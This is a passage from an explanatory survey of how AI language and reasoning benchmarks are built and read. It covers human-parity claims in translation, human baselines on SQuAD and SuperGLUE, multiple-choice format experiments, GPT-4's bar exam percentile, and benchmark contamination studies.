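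In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found another problem. About half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences were originally English news, which WMT's translators had put into Chinese for the contest. Microsoft's system was translating those sentences back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the sentences first written in Chinese did have a more varied vocabulary.

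Toral and colleagues had five people rank the translations of 49 documents, with the neighbouring sentences in view. They converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that rates competitors from their wins and losses. On text first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a significant difference. On text first written in English, the system scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, which was not a significant difference. Microsoft's own crowd ratings had the same pattern. The human translation led by about five points out of 100 on text first written in Chinese, and the lead was significant when Toral and colleagues analysed those sentences alone.

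The judges' training also affected the results. On the original Chinese text, the two professional translators' rankings showed a gap between human and machine more than twice as large as three bilingual researchers' rankings did, and the professionals agreed with each other more than the researchers did. Two professionals are too few to be conclusive, but other studies have had similar findings. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports that crowd workers tend to prefer literal machine translations and mark down human ones that depart from the reference text, so a translator may lose marks for rewording a sentence well.

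Microsoft's finding was narrower than the term "human parity" suggests. Crowd workers could not reliably tell its translations from a professional's, but they saw only isolated sentences, half of which were unusually easy. Someone reading whole articles would probably have noticed the difference.

### Translation since 2018

WMT has since fixed most of these faults. In its 2025 contest, all the texts were originally written in the language the systems translated from. The organisers used professional translators as judges for most languages and had them mark the errors in each passage, then score it out of 100. Systems received whole documents, and the organisers chose difficult ones where they had enough material.

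Machines did much better on this stricter test than Microsoft's system had in 2018. Kocmi and colleagues had human translations for 15 language pairs, and the human translation finished in the top group for only six. The best model overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or beat the human translation in 10 of the 15.

| English into | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
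| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, since each language had its own judges. The contest did not include Chinese to English, so it did not retest the 2018 claim itself. From English to Chinese, ten systems scored above the human translation. For several major languages, a claim that was premature in 2018 had therefore become true by 2025, at least for the kinds of text in the contest. For Icelandic, the best system still scored 10 points below the human translation.

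The human baseline is still a weak point. Different agencies supplied the translations for different languages, and Kocmi and colleagues warn that agency translations do not get the editing that a published book or a sworn legal translation would. The low human score for Russian may reflect a poor translation as much as good machines. Some of the judging was also weak, with one person scoring all the English-to-Czech translations. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, four judges who hardly agreed with each other gave Gemini 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6. Something had clearly gone wrong with either the translations or the scoring, so the similar scores aren't useful evidence of parity.

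Scoring by errors may also favour machines on literary texts, where systems got their highest marks. Kocmi and colleagues point out that a translation can be free of mistakes and still lose the author's voice. The English literary text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan fiction site, so the result is weak evidence of how well systems translate novels.

Automatic scoring would have given a different winner. Before the human judging, the organisers ranked all the systems with a combination of automatic metrics, and a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in every language pair but one. The human judges placed it well below the top in several languages. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that it scored so well because its developers had used similar metrics to train it.

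Later contests may not compare systems with people as clearly. Under the plans in WMT (2026), any reference translations for 2026 would be machine output that people had edited or that software had selected and reviewed. Such references can help score systems, but they don't show how well a human translator would have done alone.

### Questions about a passage

The best-known reading test of this period was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by paying crowd workers to write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of words from the passage, so a system has to find the right words but doesn't have to write its own.

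SQuAD has two metrics, exact match and F1, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the system gave, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference answer is "May 1932" and a system answers "in early May 1932", two of the system's four words match, so precision is 0.5. Both reference words appear in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is then 0.67, and exact match is zero. When a question has several reference answers, the closest one counts, and the final score is the average over all questions.

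The human score also came from crowd workers. Several answered each test question, and the researchers scored one worker's answer against the others'. If two people picked out the same date but one included an extra word, the human score fell even though both were right. A system trained on tens of thousands of these answers can learn where workers usually start and end their answers, which raises its score without improving its reading comprehension.

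The human score on SQuAD also changed with the method used to measure it. Rajpurkar and colleagues first reported a human F1 of 86.8%, but the figure that later systems had to beat was 91.2%. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, used a different method and reported a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD. The best published system at the time scored 77.8%, about 3 points below the *NewsQA* figure and 13 points below 91.2%.

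Systems passed the human score of 91.2% on SQuAD in September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). There was already evidence that a good SQuAD score did not require much understanding. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added to each passage a sentence that looked relevant but did not answer the question. For a question about who designed a bridge in Oslo, such a sentence might name the designer of a tower in Bergen. Crowd workers corrected the grammar of the added sentences. Across 16 systems, average F1 fell from 75% to 36%. The systems had apparently been looking for a sentence that resembled the question and taking a name or date of the right kind from it. All 16 were older and weaker than the systems that later passed the human score, so the experiment shows what SQuAD failed to test, but not whether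 the later systems had the same weakness.

A second version of SQuAD tested something closer to that weakness. It added more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer, written to look like answerable ones, and a system gets credit for those only if it declines to answer. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), the best system scored an F1 of 66.3% and people scored 89.5%. A program that never answered would have scored 48.9%. The gap was 23 points, compared with 5 on the original test, but systems passed the human score in less than a year, in March 2019. By 2020 the best scores were 95.4% on the first version and 93.0% on the second, above every human figure quoted here, so systems had overtaken people on the narrow task of picking out the words that crowd workers would pick.

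GLUE is a collection of language tests that gives each system a single average score. Here too, systems passed the human baseline, about a year after GLUE's release. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder collection to replace it and described the level that systems had passed as that of "non-expert humans". *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* gives a top SuperGLUE score of 90.3, above the human baseline of 89.8.

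*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examined how SuperGLUE's makers set the human baseline. For six of the tests, five crowd workers answered a sample of 100 questions, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. Systems had to answer all the questions. With 100 questions, a human score of 90% has a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to 94%. Averaging over several tests narrows that range, but not enough to make a half-point lead meaningful.

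Human scores were also measured differently from test to test. For *ReCoRD* (2018), a set of questions about news articles that became part of SuperGLUE, the human score of 91.7% came from one additional worker per question rather than a majority vote. SuperGLUE's overall human baseline of 89.8 therefore combines the scores of individual workers with those of five-person panels, and is not the score of any one person or group on the whole test.

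## Experiments with the format of multiple-choice exams

After systems passed the human baselines on SQuAD and SuperGLUE, developers began relying on multiple-choice exams, many of them written for people. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. The right answer is always among the options, so a model can pick it without being able to produce it. Several research groups have measured this effect by changing an exam's format while keeping its content.

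### How testers read a model's answer

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Testers can end the prompt with "Answer:", compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and count the most probable letter as the model's answer. Alternatively, they can let the model write a reply, with or without reasoning first, and take the letter from the text.

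Picking the answer letter to which a chatbot gives the highest probability can produce a different result from reading its full reply. Suppose a chatbot would begin its reply with "The" 95% of the time, with "A" 2% of the time and with "C" 1% of the time. The first method records A, because A is more probable than C, even if the full reply would have been "The correct answer is C". If C is correct, the score understates how well the chatbot answers in normal use. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares the two methods and concludes that chat models choose more consistently than their letter probabilities suggest.

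### What guessing and elimination add

If a model knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest, its expected score is

score = p + (1 − p) / k.

With four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 60% + 40%/4 = 70% on average. If it can always rule out two wrong options, it guesses between the other two and scores 60% + 40%/2 = 80%. A reader can correct a score for blind guessing, but that correction assumes the model guesses among all four options, so a score of 80% would give an estimate of 73% known answers instead of the true 60%.

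Some human exams discourage guessing with a penalty. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested this and other scoring rules from education on 31 models. On a question with k options, a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) points and a blank loses nothing, so a blind guess among four options earns ¼ − ¾ × ⅓ = 0 points on average. If two of the four are ruled out, a guess between the others earns ½ − ½ × ⅓ = ⅓ of a point on average. The GPT-5 models rarely left a question blank, while Command-R+, an older open model, often did. The penalty hardly changed the models' ranking, but asking the models to list the wrong options did change it.

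*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models gain from eliminating wrong options. The researchers combined the 20 options from five questions about the same long passage into one list, and asked the model to match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should do as well as before, but one that had been picking the least implausible of four options now also has to reject plausible answers to the other questions.

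| Accuracy on QuALITY, a reading test | Four options | Combined list of 20 | List of 20 with unrelated wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 74.6% | 91.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 76.1% |

The last column shows a control test. Its list is as long as the combined one, but the wrong options are right answers to questions about other passages. Every model did better on the control than on the ordinary test, so the length of the list doesn't explain the drop. A small part of the drop may be unfair, since other models checked the questions and found that 7.5% had a second defensible answer in the combined list.

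Being able to eliminate wrong options raised the weakest model's score by 24 points and the strongest model's by only 3, even when the strongest model's reasoning was turned off or kept to a minimum. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a larger drop without elimination on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where its score fell from 88.7% to 81.2%. Strong models in 2026 seem to need elimination mainly when the questions are hard for them.

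### Options without the question

A more drastic change is to remove the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline of always choosing the most common letter. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. Without the text, LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5%, 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a program wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the right answers away.

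The team tested whether the models had memorised the exams. They restored the question but left the options blank, or made all four identical, so that only a model that remembered the letter of the correct answer could do well. Scores stayed close to the baseline. The team then asked the models to infer the missing question and answer it. In 43 cases on ARC, LLaMA-2 inferred a question that one of the options answered, and chose the right answer. Of those questions, 42% meant the same as the original.

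Newer models can also answer many multiple-choice questions from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC this way. The reasoning that models wrote before answering included some shallow shortcuts, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or inferred the question. When models tried to infer the question on ARC, they guessed the original in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, although this reasoning passed three standard checks.

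Some of the successes came from badly written questions. One question was which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given only the options, chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the shortcut stopped working.

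In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked for cues in the answer options by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answers without seeing the questions. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which probably made them easier to recognise. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, so an ordinary model uses fewer of these cues.

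Reasoning may help models use these cues. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), every reasoning model scored higher than every non-reasoning model when given only the answer options, and the best, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above chance. However, those models also differ in other ways. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger switched reasoning on and off in the same model, reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of 36 comparisons with the options alone and in 25 with the full question.

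None of these studies gave people the options alone, so they don't show that a well-read person would do worse than the models. They also don't show that a model ignores the question when it has one. The most recent evidence suggests that high scores don't depend on recognising the exam. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) asked 14 models to reconstruct medical exam questions from their options. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four, but they were still accurate on the rest.

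### Moving the right answer

Reordering the answer options is one of the cleanest format experiments because it doesn't change the content of the question. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU in the original order, 68.2% when every right answer was A, and 41.2% when every right answer was D. GPT-3.5 Turbo was biased toward C, and its score ranged from 60.9% to 74.2% depending on the position of the right answer.

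The models could have been favouring a letter or a position in the list. To separate the two, the team shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C. This hardly changed the imbalance in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option greatly reduced it. The letters were therefore the main cause, although some other models also favoured certain positions.

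These preferences don't necessarily inflate an ordinary exam score. If the right answers are spread evenly, a model that favours A gains on some questions and loses on others. LLaMA-30B's scores with the right answers at A, at B, at C and at D average 53.4%, almost the same as its original score. The preferences mainly make individual answers less reliable. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a case in which Phi-3-mini, a small model, was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A in all four orders of the options, and was right only when A was "heat".

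Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested whether newer but mostly small models choose the same answer content when the options are reordered. They presented each of 1,140 MMLU questions with its options in four orders. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23% and Llama-3.1-8B on 55%. Some of these changes come from ordinary guessing on questions the model can't answer. On the easier ARC questions, the figures were 6%, 8% and 30%.

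Reasoning before answering cut GPT-4.1 mini's rate of changed answers by 7 percentage points and raised its accuracy from 81.8% to 89.1%. Llama's accuracy also rose, and it no longer favoured particular letters, but it changed its answers about as often as before. The largest models of 2026 probably change their answers less often than these four, but Hanna and Feng did not test them.

### Replacing the right answer

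*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right answer to 68 of the new questions. All six models did worse on these 68 than on the original versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Because there were only 68 questions, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop is wide, from about 3 to 19 points.

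Bedi and colleagues argued that the medicine in the questions had not changed, so a drop in score suggests that a model was matching patterns instead of reasoning. But the changed questions are also more demanding, because the model can no longer look for one good option and has to be confident enough to reject them all. No doctors or students answered the changed questions, so the study can't separate these explanations.

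*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 28 models on MMLU, a general exam. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7% when "none of the above" was the right answer. The paper also cites an earlier study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when that was the right answer. The students took a different test, so the two drops aren't strictly comparable, but people's scores can clearly fall by a large amount too.

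As a further control, Tam and colleagues used "none of the above" as a wrong option. Scores hardly changed, so the phrase alone did not cause the original drop. They also trained Llama 3 8B on questions containing the phrase. Its accuracy when "none of the above" was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, which suggests that part of the drop came from unfamiliarity. However, its accuracy when the phrase was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so some of the gain probably came from the model choosing the phrase more often.

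Eltahir and colleagues ran a similar test on 2026 models. They deleted two of every five right answers from their combined lists and told the models they could reply "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still answered 17% of the questions whose right answer had been deleted, and seven of the eight open-weight models answered 87% to 100% of them. When each question had its own short list with "none of these" as an option, the rates fell to between 10% and 56%, but most models also rejected more right answers. How often a model answers when it should decline therefore depends heavily on how the test lets it decline.

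### Answers in the model's own words

People rarely give a chatbot four options to choose from when they ask it a question. Chandak and colleagues therefore removed the options and had models write their own answers. A second model then judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer, a method they call answer matching. Recent models used as graders agreed with human graders about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. The method assumes that the reference answer is right, but audits of answer keys have often found errors.

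Many exam questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", make no sense without their options. The researchers kept only questions that two people judged specific enough and to have a single answer, which removed more than half. On the 126 remaining questions from GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, accuracy fell by more than 20% without the options, and the best model scored 60%. Several models also changed places in the ranking.

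Nananukul and Kejriwal found a larger drop in 2026. When they withheld the options from three medical exams, average accuracy across 14 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, had scored 94.7% on MedQA with the options. The test without options used all 2,576 questions, including those that depend on their options, so the drop overstates how much the models had relied on seeing the answer. Doctors would probably also have done worse without the options, but the study didn't test this.

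An experiment by Hanna and Feng suggests another reason for such drops. They had GPT-4.1 mini answer MMLU questions without the options, then had a model match each answer to one of the options. GPT-4.1 mini scored 81.6% this way, compared with 81.8% when it saw the options from the start. The matching step can give credit for a vague or nearly right answer that a stricter grader would reject. Options may therefore help partly by showing the expected wording and level of detail, which is less worrying than if they gave away the answer. Trials with real users test a separate question, whether a model's written advice helps anyone.

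### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

The dispute over GPT-4's bar exam result was about the human baseline. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the licensing exam for US lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test takers. The exam is half multiple choice and half essays. GPT-4 scored about 298 out of 400, well above Arizona's high pass mark of 273, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

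In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted GPT-4's reported score for the sake of argument and examined which test-takers it was compared with. The 90th-percentile figure matches a chart of people who took the Illinois exam in February. Most of them had already failed the July exam, and repeat takers tend to score much lower than first-time takers.

| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
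|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-time scores follow a bell curve around the published average and worked out its width from New York's pass rate. On that curve, 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Among those who pass, the share below GPT-4 is (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%.

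VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test reject the lower percentile. But for a claim about "test takers", the July or first-time group is a fairer comparison than one made up largely of people who had failed. The group that passed is the right one for comparing GPT-4 with new lawyers. GPT-4's reported score was a clear pass whichever group is used.

The essay half of that score is less certain. The original researchers graded the essays themselves, using sample answers from Maryland instead of the official rubric, and had not trained as bar exam graders. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result, with 75.6% correct compared with the original 75.7%, but the score depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% when the prompt just asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt described the exam and included worked examples. Among first-time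 candidates, those scores were at the 64th and 87th percentiles on the multiple-choice half.

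## Leaked and saturated tests: language models given new questions

The format experiments reused published exam questions, which may have been in a language model's training data along with the answers. To find out how much this matters, researchers search training data for copies of a test or write new questions that no model can have been trained on.

### How questions leak, and how researchers find out

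Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where benchmark makers usually publish their questions. Other people copy the questions and official solutions to sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code. Leaks also happen late in training, when developers train a model on collections of practice problems. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that one such collection, used to train the open model Olmo 3, contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word. Olmo's developers had been reporting the model's ZebraLogic score, and have since fixed the error.

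The most direct check for a leak is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words. Outsiders can rarely do this because most companies keep their data private. The search also misses reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues used AI models to find training examples that set the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Many of them are probably not leaks in the usual sense, since any large collection of code will include a program that flattens a nested list, one of the MBPP exercises.

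Researchers can look for leaked test questions without access to the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of a question and checked whether they could produce the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this for 54.6% of the competition problems in MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could do it for any question in LiveMathBench, a newer test. The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only the first part. This is strong evidence of a leak, because skill at maths doesn't help a model guess the missing text. A model can also benefit from a leaked question that it can't recite, so failing this check doesn't rule out a leak.

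The leak had already misled researchers. Several groups had reported that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when training rewarded answers at random. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

Another check is to test a model on questions written after its training data was collected, since it can't have trained on them. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) keeps adding new, dated programming problems, so testers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. A drop after the cutoff suggests a leak, although the later problems may simply be harder.

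Comparing old and new models on the same benchmark works less well. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tried this with 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model was recent enough to have seen the questions. A larger collection included some older models, but they were also much weaker, so the comparison could not separate the effect of a leak from the effect of ability.

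### GSM1k: a school maths test written again

The cleanest check is to write an equivalent test from scratch. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They showed writers three GSM8K problems and asked them to write new ones that took a given number of steps to solve, without help from AI. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team dropped the problem if the two answers differed. The final test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems with answers about as large as those in GSM8K, and the team kept it private.

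The team also checked that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. Nineteen people tried to pick the one new problem out of a set of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others had 15 minutes for each test and solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two early models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both tests. ImageNetV2 had no comparable human check before its release, and its photographs turned out to be harder than the originals.

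Scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems in GSM1k. Chance could produce a difference of about three points for a model that scores around 80%, so the largest drops are real but the smallest may be due to chance. Microsoft's Phi models and the Mistral models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, and the Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, did about as well on the new problems as on the old. Even the models whose scores fell could do a good deal of maths. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, for example, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

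The leading models may have scored about as well on the new questions because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall, and a company is unlikely to filter the data for just one of its models.

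The drops probably had causes besides leaked questions. Scores tended to fall further for models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability, which suggests memorisation, but there were clear exceptions. Llemma's published training data contained a few GSM8K problems, but its score hardly fell. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the test's text a fairly low probability. Some developers may have trained on problems similar to GSM8K's, or released whichever version of their model scored best on the test.

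### Coding problems that resemble the training data

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, studied three families of open models whose training data is public. For each problem in MBPP and in HumanEval, another Python test, they searched the data for code resembling the official solution. They measured resemblance by the number of edits needed to turn one program into the other, and with Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student code, which ignores variable names. They then compared the tenth of the problems most like the training data with the tenth least like it.

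| Largest model in each family | MBPP, most similar | MBPP, least similar | HumanEval, most similar | HumanEval, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase | 72.0% | 22.0% | 75.0% | 31.3% |
| Pythia | 40.0% | 8.0% | 56.3% | 0% |
| CodeGen-NL | 48.0% | 6.0% | 62.5% | 0% |

The gaps range from 32 to 62.5 percentage points. The HumanEval figures are rough, because a tenth of that test is only 16 problems.

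Common code may also be easier to write, which would produce a gap without any memorisation. Riddell and colleagues tested this by comparing models with different training data. StarCoderBase's data contained a match for 104 of the 500 MBPP problems, and the model solved 71.2% of these and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL, which was trained on other data, solved 11.5% of the same 104 problems and 19.6% of the whole test, so the 104 problems were not especially easy.

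These gaps are between the two extremes of each test, so they overstate the effect on a published score. StarCoderBase scored 41.6% on all of MBPP and 33.8% without the matched problems. Some of the matches were also false. Dolos gave a perfect similarity score to two programs, one that counts the positive numbers in a list and one that counts the negative numbers.

### How many points a leak is worth

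In several recent experiments, researchers deliberately leaked test material into models' training data, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model trained on three copies of six reasoning tests. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) invented coding tasks that depended on an arbitrary private fact, then trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for half of the tasks. Without the fact a model could only guess, so any gain had to come from the leak. Xiao and Cheng analysed models that other researchers had trained on test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test.

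| Experiment | What the models saw | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Cheng | The test questions | 18.7 |
| *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* | Three copies of six tests | 10.8 |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Reworded questions, at a realistic rate | 10 to 11 |
| Singh | Private facts needed for the answers | 3.2 to 10.7 |

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the gain on MuSR questions that the model had not seen in any form. Gains of this kind mostly did not carry over to related tests, and the model had apparently learned something about the style of the test. The researchers found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data they searched, so their figure shows how much such a leak could raise a score, not how much Olmo's score was inflated.

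The effect also depends on how often a model sees a question and what it is trained on afterwards. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found that four copies of each question added 15 points to a small model's score. The larger OLMo-7B gained 17 points from a leak partway through training, but lost 87% of that gain after further training on clean data. Answers that require a full written solution are harder to memorise. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, the larger test from which MATH-500 comes. Ten copies made little difference, while about 100 brought scores close to the maximum. The whole gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the questions.

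Estimates for models in actual use are less certain. Bordt and colleagues cite Meta's estimate that overlap with the training data may have added up to 8 points to Llama 3's score on one common-sense test and up to 14 on another. Xiao and Cheng compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The models ranked almost identically on both versions, with a correlation of 0.997, and none moved more than three places. The largest advantage on the original wording was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

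Xiao and Cheng conclude that leaks raise most models' scores by similar amounts. They would have found the same ranking result if most of the models had not seen leaked questions, so it is better evidence that rankings are reliable than that scores are inflated. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Rewording questions does not expose a model that trained on reworded versions, but such models were detected in a second comparison with newly written questions, and the ranking stayed nearly the same.

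### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

Changing the details of old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For some models, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible. The team suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

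Critics replied that the new questions were harder. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* examined the template that Apple's paper gives as an example. The original question involves 62 toys, but the template generates totals between 100 and 500, and models make more mistakes with bigger numbers. The bigger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by an estimated 4.5 points. Its actual drop across all the templates was 5.9 points.

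*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models and confirmed that the numbers in the new questions were larger overall. Only eight models' scores changed significantly, and the larger numbers could explain half of those cases. With only 100 original questions, the test could easily miss a drop of a few points, so the other models' scores may have fallen slightly. But the results are too weak to support a general claim that language models can't reason.

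Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in scores when they added an irrelevant clause to questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0% on questions of this kind.

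*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions, and scores dropped about as much as in the original study. Many of the new clauses were ambiguous, such as one that gave last month's price as well as the current one. On the 117 questions whose clauses GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant, scores fell by only 0 to 2 points. The GPT-4o version tested was already available in 2024, so its smaller drop on these questions came from the questions and not from progress in AI.

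The filter may have removed fair questions along with the ambiguous ones. It discarded 88% of the questions, and a second AI judge, which often disagreed with the first, discarded 64%. The drops were statistically indistinguishable from zero whichever judge selected the questions. Still, a careful pupil would count the small kiwis. The 2024 models probably did have some trouble ignoring irrelevant facts, but less than the original scores suggested.

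### Written proofs at the 2025 olympiads

Most maths benchmarks check only the final answer, so a model can score well with faulty reasoning. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues tested written proofs instead. That March, they gave 11 of the best reasoning models the new problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, one of the country's hardest school competitions. The proofs got low marks, even though such models were doing very well in contests that require only a numerical answer. The researchers concluded that current models were substantially limited in their ability to write rigorous proofs.

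In July, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in a post cited by *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). Both competitions used new problems, so leaked solutions are an unlikely explanation for the improvement. The systems and problems were different, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better elicitation, such as more computing time per problem. The March finding was correct for the models tested, but it was out of date as a statement about AI within about four months.

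### What happens near the ceiling

As models improve, a test can also become saturated. By June 2024, the top models scored over 95% on GSM8K. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* points out that models can still differ above the human baseline, so passing it does not by itself make a test saturated.

The same study measures saturation with an index, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives as

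S = exp(−R²), where R = Δ / SE.

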